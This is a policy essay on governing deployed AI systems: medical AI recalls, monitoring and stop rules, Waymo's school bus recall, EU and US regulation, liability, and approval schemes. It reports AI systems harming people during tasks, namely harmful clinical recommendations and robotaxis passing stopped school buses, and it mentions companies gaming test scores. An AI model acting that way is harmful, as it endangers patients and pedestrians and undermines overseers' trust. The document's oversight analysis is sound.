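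*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after approval. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. This suggests that clinical studies before approval help prevent recalls, but the evidence became weaker when the researchers adjusted for other features. The most frequently reported problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a hospital would miss if it monitored only a model's accuracy.

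Ren and colleagues searched two databases covering the United States and 18 European countries and found no problem reports for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Hospitals therefore got no warning from public reports for roughly half of the devices that manufacturers later recalled.

Reports are also a poor measure of how common a problem is. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. Near misses are normally far more common than injuries, so most near misses probably go unreported. The reports also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody recorded how many times people used the devices without trouble.

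Studies that follow a system in one place are more informative. The same review describes a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose warnings became less reliable over time, with more false positives. It also describes 16 clinics in Kenya where a language model advised staff. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final patient record. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days. Both kinds of monitoring were useful, because patient outcomes alone would not have revealed the 67 bad entries, and the model's outputs alone might have led the clinics to withdraw a tool that was doing no measurable harm to patients overall.

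### Stop rules and the response to a failure

Before anything goes wrong, an operator should decide what would make it stop using the system. After an incident, the people who built the system can argue that the case was unusual, and the system stays in use while they argue. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend giving each stage of a system's use its own indicators, a responsible person, a threshold and a response. They present this as a proposal to test, because there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

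For the payment system, the rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| 13 errors in 390 checked payments | Staff review every payment over €1,000 | Staff find the cause, and a fresh sample of 390 has at most eight errors |
| The share of payments blocked doubles within an hour | The old fixed rules take over | Engineers find the cause and replay that hour's payments correctly |
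| The system approves a large transfer to a known criminal account | It loses the power to approve large transfers | The corrected system blocks that transfer and similar ones in tests |
| The supplier changes the model | The new version runs silently while the old one stays in use | The new version passes the original release gates |

The return condition in the first row is deliberately strict. A system with a 4% error rate would meet the limit of eight errors less than 3% of the time, but a system back at 2% would fail it about 38% of the time, and the bank would then have to check another sample.

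One named person must have the power to stop the system, with a deputy for nights and holidays. That person should not need permission to stop it, but should need someone else's agreement to restart it. The bank should also accept some unnecessary stops. If a day on the old rules costs €20,000 and a new scam would cost €500,000 a day, it pays to switch as soon as the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

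20,000 / 500,000 = 4%

The bank can narrow the ODD to the cases it still trusts instead of switching everything off. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways. Staff then save the logs before anything overwrites them, tell affected customers, and make any report to the regulator that the law requires. Engineers try to reproduce the failure, because otherwise they would be guessing at the correction. They test the correction on the case that failed, on variations of it, and on everything the system used to get right. The bank then brings the system back in stages, as it would a new release.

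### When a supplier changes the model

An operator that rents a model from another company may not know when the model changes. Bajaj lists unannounced supplier updates as a separate type of failure, in which the operator's system behaves differently even though the operator has changed nothing.

The best defence is a contract that lets the operator stay on a fixed version and guarantees notice before the supplier withdraws it. The operator can also keep a set of stored cases and run them through the system every night. If an update changes 1% of decisions, the chance that at least one of 500 stored cases changes is

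1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

A language model can give different answers to the same question without any update, so the operator first has to measure how much the answers vary on an ordinary night. The operator should also compare measures other than accuracy. Bajaj cites a study in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The operator can use stored cases to detect changes in the model but not in the world, so the checks on current payments are still necessary.

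### The school bus recall

The fault behind Waymo's school bus recall also began with an update, although Waymo wrote this one itself. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had long equipped its cars with a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the feature did not make cars drive past stopped school buses until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then judged that they were in its way and drove on.

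Waymo's monitoring found an early case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. Engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. By then the media had reported on a car in Atlanta, which led NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. The Atlanta case also prompted the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras. The district found a series of violations that none of its drivers had reported, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

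Waymo decided on a software fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November Austin ISD's lawyers sent the company a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

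Those five incidents are weaker evidence against the fix than they appear, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the videos run only to 14 November, three days before the last cars received the new version.

That explanation does not account for the later violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reported that on 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. On 10 December Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles, which covered the software change it had already made. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reported further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January 2026,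 bringing the district's total to 24.

In January the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own investigation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) noted that none of the incidents had involved a collision. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the 12 January case and describes a different failure from the one in the recall. The car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, which no correction to the car's priorities could have prevented.

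The NTSB later added an incident of 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

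### How to tell whether a fix has worked

The violations after 17 November show that the fix did not eliminate the problem, but it is much harder to tell whether the fix reduced it. Before the fix was complete, the Austin district recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Between 17 November and 12 January it recorded five in roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays. The old rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if the fix had changed nothing, a count of five or fewer would occur about a quarter of the time. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin in January that it had seen "material improvement", but the district's figures neither confirm nor refute this.

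NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix doesn't settle the question either. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the recall query. Even if the fix halved the weekly rate of incidents, most of them could still have happened after it because that period was much longer.

The absence of citations since March is better evidence of improvement. At the old Austin rate, the roughly 20 school weeks from late March to early November would have produced around 30 violations. A fall from 30 to none is too large to be luck. But Waymo may have changed its routes or its instructions to remote workers as well as its software. A citation also requires a camera and a police officer who reviews the video, so some violations could go uncited. NHTSA has not published how many incidents it knows of since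 March.

There may also have been more than one fault. Waymo's recall report linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations the district had counted by then. Some citations may not have reached the company yet. But Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argued that the stated cause did not match the videos, because many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed. If he is right, cars would still have passed buses for another reason even if Waymo had perfectly repaired the fault in the recall report. Investigators should therefore sort incidents by cause, then compare the counts from before and after a fix.

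They also need to count how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus so they can compare violations per encounter. Without this count, both sides' comparisons have been inconclusive. Waymo said its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman replied that the cameras had caught Waymo cars 24 times in a fleet of about 200, while only around 1% of Austin's human drivers had been caught. But a robotaxi drives all day and probably encounters far more school buses than a private car.

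Police figures on repeat offenders support a better objection. About 98% of the people cited in Austin in the first semester were not cited again. But Waymo's cars all run the same software, so each new violation is in effect a repeat offence by the same driver.

Koopman argued that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its ODD until it could prove that it had solved the problem. It could have stayed off the roads during the hours the district requested, avoided known bus stops, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading children. Waymo refused to suspend service. After the San Antonio flood and the freeway incidents, by contrast, it restricted its cars within about a day. Avoiding school buses would have disrupted service more, since the district's request covered more than eight hours of each school day. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also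 considered how often human drivers pass school buses. Waymo and the district could have agreed on a stop rule before the cars arrived, specifying how many violations would suspend service near buses and how many encounters without a violation, checked against the district's own cameras, would restore it.

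## What policy should require before deployment

The law does not yet require most operators to do the work described so far. The EU's AI Act reserves its main duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring but not AI that detects financial fraud, such as the bank's payment system. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers such a fraud model, but a bank will not face "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring it. Under either set of rules, the bank could start using the system without showing anyone its failure rate.

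### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines two kinds of high-risk system. Stand-alone systems do a listed job in a field such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. The others are built into products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are that the technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Driverless cars fall mostly under separate vehicle law.

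Four of these duties correspond closely to the steps an operator should take anyway.

**Risk management.** The current text of the EU AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the developer to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The developer must also test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. The article does not set the thresholds or define "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting it using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, under which a developer would have to add a cheap safeguard that reduced the risk further, even if the system already beat current practice.

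**Accuracy.** *Article 15* requires a system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions. The article sets no number and does not mention the mix of cases used to measure accuracy, so the testers with different shares of cats and dogs could declare 94% and 86% for the same system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal shortcomings in the article.

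Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight, so that people can understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. Under Article 26, the operator must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

**Monitoring.** *Article 72* requires the developer to collect performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan.

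For most stand-alone systems, the developer decides whether it has met these duties. *Article 43* requires "internal control", in which no outside body takes part. The developer checks its own quality management and technical documents, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems later if self-assessment works badly and there are enough assessors.

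The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for older systems. A developer that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new duties. The exemption ends if the developer significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The exemption is fair to companies that built their products under the old rules, but it also gives them a reason to leave a flawed design alone, because repairing it could trigger the full set of duties.

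### American rules for banks and federal agencies

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued their guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under this guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it, even if it bought the model. If an urgent need forces the bank to start earlier, it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. Independent experts with enough standing to force changes provide what the guidance calls "effective challenge". The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

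SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's fraud classifier but not an agent that issues refunds, which the regulators expect the bank's general risk management to cover. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so it hardly addresses other harms, such as a customer being unable to buy medicine because the system has blocked her card.

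US federal agencies have firmer rules for their own AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires them to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. These practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, and staff training. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make each high-impact system comply or stop using it.

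FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a system may be correct, but an outsider can't tell unless the agency publishes its reasons.

The rules also give one official two conflicting jobs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes each agency's chief AI officer as a "change agent" and AI advocate. The same officer can exempt small pilots and waive requirements that would impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies must report and publish their waivers (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*), which offers some protection.

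### Cars and medical devices

American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. None of those standards tests how well software drives, and NHTSA does not approve a driverless car before it goes on the road. It can investigate afterwards and require a recall. Some states, including California, also require permits.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before anyone may use it as self-driving. The Act's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter standard than the one in Waymo's crash record, which compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, also requires approval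 before sale. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents and has the car tested.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI before sale, usually by checking whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Manufacturers often show this without testing the device prospectively on patients. They can also have the FDA approve a plan for future updates, so that the planned updates do not each need a new review.

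| Regime | Who decides before use | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most stand-alone high-risk AI | The developer | Starts on 2 December 2027 |
| EU, AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing law | Starts on 2 August 2028 |
| US banks | The bank | In effect, but not enforceable |
| US federal agencies' high-impact AI | The agency | Deadline passed on 3 April 2026 |
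| US driverless cars (federal rules) | The manufacturer | In force, with recalls afterwards |
| UK driverless cars | The government | Act passed, not yet fully implemented |
| US medical AI | The FDA, usually by comparison | In force |

### A stated ODD

Requiring a stated ODD would add little work, and most other requirements depend on one. A failure rate can't be interpreted without knowing the conditions in which it was measured, and an investigator needs the ODD to judge whether an accident happened within the stated conditions. The AI Act requires only an "intended purpose", which is weaker. For example, "helping doctors detect pneumonia" is a purpose, but an ODD would also specify which X-ray machines, which patients and how busy a ward.

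The main danger is that companies will use the operational design domain (ODD) to avoid blame. A robotaxi company could exclude "hazardous weather" and then argue that every flooded street was outside the ODD. Regulators can discourage this by requiring the system to detect when it is leaving the ODD and to have a tested fallback, and by counting accidents just outside the boundary as well as those inside it.

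A general-purpose model's uses have no natural limit, so the operator is better placed than the developer to write a useful ODD. A bank that uses such a model for refunds knows which customers, amounts and accounts are involved. The duty to write the ODD should therefore fall on whoever chooses the use, and should apply again when the use changes. SR 26-2 recommends additional analysis in that case, because using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk.

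### Independent evidence on failure rates

Developers' performance figures can be badly wrong for a particular user. Epic reported an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis model, but researchers in Michigan measured 0.63.

Recalls of medical AI give some idea of the benefit of requiring evidence before approval. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 7.8% of AI devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. If the studies caused the whole difference, requiring them for 19 more devices would prevent about one recall. That benefit would justify a study for a device that diagnoses strokes, but not for software that measures bones. The difference weakened when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices, so the true benefit may be smaller. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because some correct a label and some harmful devices stay on sale.

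The main objections to independent testing are cost and capacity. A small hospital needs as many test cases as a large one to reach the same bound, and there may be too few qualified assessors. The assessor may also be less independent than it looks, because the developer can generally choose the assessor where the AI Act requires an outside assessment. SR 26-2 sets a better standard on paper, because its reviewers need expertise, independence and enough influence to change the result. A regulator could get closer to that standard by assigning assessors at random and charging developers a fixed fee.

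#### Rules on process or on results

A rule can regulate how a company works or how well its system performs. Process rules require hazard analysis, documentation and review. They apply to systems whose failures nobody can yet measure, but a company can complete every document and still sell a bad product, as the Nimrod safety case showed. Performance rules set a numerical target and let companies choose how to meet it, but a company can tune its system to the test.

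Aviation uses both measurement and design analysis. Regulators can measure common failures, but they have to rely on design analysis for the rarest ones because testing would take too long. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, according to the zero-failure bound. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to fly that many hours.

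Separate requirements for frequent errors and disasters would also suit AI. For frequent errors, a rule can set a maximum rate and require the upper confidence bound, rather than the observed rate, to stay below it. For disasters, the rule should require enforced limits on the damage, because no practical test can show that disasters are rare enough.

### A tested override

Nearly every set of AI rules requires human oversight, but few require anyone to show that it works. The AI Act, for example, says that overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is difficult to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers neglects two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context of its use. A developer can warn about over-reliance in the manual but does not decide how many alerts an analyst has to clear in an hour.

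Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, criticized policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 after surveying 41 of them. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and often fail to improve the result. If oversight does not work, he adds, requiring it makes a flawed tool look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee overseeing it. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should first have to justify using one at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

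The experiments on doctors and on people who oversee agents support the first argument. But overseers do better with a few doubtful cases than with a long stream of routine ones, so the evidence counts against careless oversight more than against oversight in general.

The second argument is harder to test because nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected if they could not promise human review. It is still plausible. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it.

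Defenders of oversight rules can reply that an override has uses besides catching errors. Someone must be able to stop a system that has plainly gone wrong, and a person refused a benefit needs someone to appeal to. Dropping the requirement would remove these protections as well as the false sense of security. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that the Act directs oversight especially at risks that remain after other safeguards, which makes a weak override a more serious problem.

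A simple accounting rule can meet both sides' concerns. An operator may count human review as a safeguard only at the rate at which its reviewers have been shown to catch errors, for instance in tests with planted errors. If the operator hasn't measured that rate, the regulator should treat it as zero and require the system to meet the limit by itself, so that untested review can't make a bad tool look safe. The operator must still provide a working stop control and a route of appeal. However, testing with planted errors takes staff time, and a small clinic may see too few cases to measure the rate precisely.

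### A monitoring plan with stop rules

The AI Act requires a monitoring plan, but neither Article 72 nor Article 26 sets a level of failure at which use must stop. An operator must suspend a system when it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. That wording allows the kind of dispute Waymo and the Austin school district had. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for stand-alone systems.

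Requiring companies to set a stop rule in advance would settle some of these arguments before anyone has a stake in the answer. But a badly written rule can punish careful companies. Suppose two banks' systems both make errors on 2% of payments. If one bank checks five payments a day and the other checks 100, the first will find about three errors a month and the second about 60. A rule that stops any system with ten known errors in a month would shut down only the system at the bank that checks more. The rule should instead use the error rate among checked payments, and require a minimum number of checks so that a company can't avoid the threshold by checking too few.

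A company will also know little about its system's normal performance when it writes the first version of the plan. It should be free to change the thresholds later, as long as it gives the regulator its reasons and does not make the change during an incident. Stopping the system can itself do harm, as when stalled robotaxis block fire engines, so the plan must also describe the fallback.

### Incident reporting

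Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, which matters because a company can overwrite faulty software within hours.

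It is unclear how much of the duty to report serious incidents applies today. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the duty as starting on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone that chapter. But it did postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so developers may not know what they have to report before December 2027. The Commission's guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but only a draft was published that September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

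Shared reports can reveal a fault that would look like bad luck to any one operator. But many problems have not appeared in public reports so far, including those with about half of the recalled medical AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied.

Current rules mostly cover harm that has already happened. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Regulators would learn more if companies also reported defined near misses and how often the system faced the hazard. If companies report only the number of near misses, a growing fleet can look more dangerous each year simply because it faces the hazard more often.

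Companies will object that each report is evidence for a future lawsuit. American aviation offers a partial answer, since pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar scheme for AI could protect reports of near misses and leave victims free to sue over actual harm.

### Liability and insurance

Some economists and companies would rather let operators deploy what they like and make them pay for any damage. An operator usually knows more about its system than a regulator does, and liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Liability also covers failures that regulators did not foresee.

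The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that a company will take too little care if it cannot pay for the harm it causes, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Suppose a company with €10 million in assets runs a system with a 1% chance each year of causing €100 million of damage. The expected harm is €1 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only €100,000, because it can lose no more than its assets. A safeguard costing €300,000 a year would halve the chance of the accident. It would save society €500,000 a year but the company only €50,000, so the company won't buy it.

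Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer lowers the premium for companies that install the safeguard. British law already uses insurance to get victims of self-driving cars paid quickly. The insurer compensates them first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Insurers face two problems with AI. New systems have short records, so the premium is partly a guess. Customers may also share a model, so one fault could cause many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance each year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about €10 million a year and will rarely pay twice that. If one faulty update would hit every operator at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of a €1 billion bill. It will either charge much more or exclude AI from the policy.

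Victims can also find it hard to prove what went wrong. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes this easier by including software and letting courts presume a defect in some cases. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A customer who loses money because an AI system wrongly blocked a payment would have to rely on other laws.

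Liability works best for frequent, traceable harms that the operator can afford to compensate. Liability alone is a poor safeguard against disasters or small harms spread over so many people that nobody sues.

### Approval beforehand or correction afterwards

Approval before deployment would not necessarily have prevented the failures that led to Waymo's recalls. Supporters of approval cite these recalls because the cars drove into a flood and past school buses before any regulator had examined how they handled either. But an assessor in 2024 might not have thought to test a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The school bus fault arrived in a software update in August 2025, so approving an earlier version would not have prevented it. An approval system therefore needs rules for which updates require a new review. The AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", and it will take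 time to establish whether a change in how a car predicts other road users would count.

Approval also takes time, during which people go without a system that might help them. A rough calculation shows when a review is worth its delay. Let *p* be the chance that the system is harmful and *q* the chance that the review discovers this. *H* is the number of deaths a harmful system would cause before somebody withdrew it. A good system saves *B* lives a year, and the review takes *t* years. The review saves more lives than it costs if

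p × q × H > (1 − p) × B × t

Suppose a good system would save 100 lives a year and a harmful one would kill 400 people before it was withdrawn. A six-month review that catches half of harmful systems is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is harmful exceeds 20%. If better monitoring cut the deaths from 400 to 100, the chance would have to exceed 50%. If the deaths stayed at 400 but the review took only a month, the chance would have to exceed only 4%.

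Approval before deployment is most valuable where correction is slow. The typical recall of a medical AI device comes more than a year after approval, whereas Waymo took its cars off freeways within about a day. On speed alone, prior approval is easier to justify for diagnostic software than for a robotaxi software update. In both cases, a staged release limits the deaths a bad system can cause and lets a good one start helping some people early. Utah did roughly this with AI prescriptions.

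The calculation leaves out trust and fairness. People who bear the risk without using the system, such as pedestrians, may reasonably want to be asked for permission first, even if deployment is expected to reduce deaths.

### Certificates that expire

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes requiring a certificate for each use of an AI system. The applicant describes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people overseeing it, its shutdown controls and its intended use. An assessor scores this combination from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control, and ease of audit. The system gets a certificate only if every score reaches the threshold for that country and field, so excellent accuracy cannot make up for missing shutdown controls. The certificate has an expiry date, and the authority can suspend it after a serious incident,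 a change beyond the approved scope, or the discovery that the evidence was wrong.

Licensing a use rather than a model is attractive because it fits the evidence that the same model can do well in one hospital and badly in another. The rule for safety-critical uses is also attractive. The lower end of each score's confidence interval has to reach the threshold, so a lack of evidence counts against the applicant.

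That second rule would be strict. Utah requires Nolla's acne system to agree with physicians on 95% of its first 100 patients. If the lower confidence bound had to reach 95%, the system could disagree with physicians on at most one of them. A system with a true agreement rate of 98% would fail that test about 60% of the time. Testing more patients would fix this but take longer.

Other parts of the proposal need work. Saparning gives no method for calculating the scores, which is the hardest step. The formula also defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, but then approves systems whose score is high enough. Saparning presumably means a high score to indicate low risk. To expose fake audits, the proposal relies on cryptographic hashes, codes that change if anyone edits a file. A hash can reveal that someone altered an audit after filing it, but not that the audit was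 false from the start.

Enforcement would come mainly from insurers, who would refuse to cover a system without a valid certificate. This could work faster than legislation, but only if insurers are willing to cover AI at all. Automatic suspension could be dangerous. If a city's robotaxis lost their licence at five in the afternoon and stopped where they were, the result would resemble the San Francisco power outage. A suspension should therefore allow a short, supervised wind-down unless continuing is more dangerous than stopping. Saparning expects whoever runs the scheme to earn "economic rents", which is a reason to have a public body run it or to license several competing certifiers.

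A trial in one field would be a sensible start. Regulators could test expiry dates without the scoring system by making existing approvals lapse after two years unless the company submits new evidence.

### Stricter demands as autonomy rises

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. They suggest that organisations require minimum consistency and safety scores before deploying an agent beyond a pilot.

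The measured catch rate shows how much stricter the requirement should be. If a system's error rate is *e* and reviewers catch a share *q* of its errors, the rate that reaches customers is

e × (1 − q)

Suppose a regulator accepts an error rate of 2% for a system whose reviewers catch 80% of errors. Errors then reach customers in 0.4% of cases, so a system without reviewers should have an error rate no higher than that. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as in Anthropic's test, errors reach customers in 1.7% of cases. Reviewers who catch so few errors hardly justify a looser standard.

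Autonomy also includes what the system can do before anyone intervenes. An agent that drafts refunds and one that sends them may make the same mistakes, but the bank can correct a draft without losing money. The table shows one way to combine the two considerations. Each row adds to the one above.

| What the system can do | What the operator should have to show before use |
|---|---|
| Advise a person who decides | A stated ODD, an error rate measured on its own cases, and a measured catch rate |
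| Take actions that the operator can undo | Enforced permissions and spending limits, a timed test of the override, and stop rules |
| Take actions that nobody can undo | An independent assessment, approval before use, and insurance for the largest loss its permissions allow |

SR 26-2 describes detailed practices for conventional models but leaves out agents, which act with the least supervision. The regulators have a fair reason for the omission, since detailed technical rules for agents would be out of date within months. But the requirements in the table, such as a spending limit and a timed drill, do not depend on how an agent works, so they apply equally to this year's model and next year's.

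Companies would have an incentive to claim the first row, which demands the least, by keeping an employee to click "approve". Regulators should classify a system by what would reach the outside world if that employee approved everything. Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies can also game the scores, or treat a pass as proof of safety to justify deploying too early. A regulator can make gaming harder by drawing some test cases from the operator's recent records and keeping those cases secret until the day of the test.
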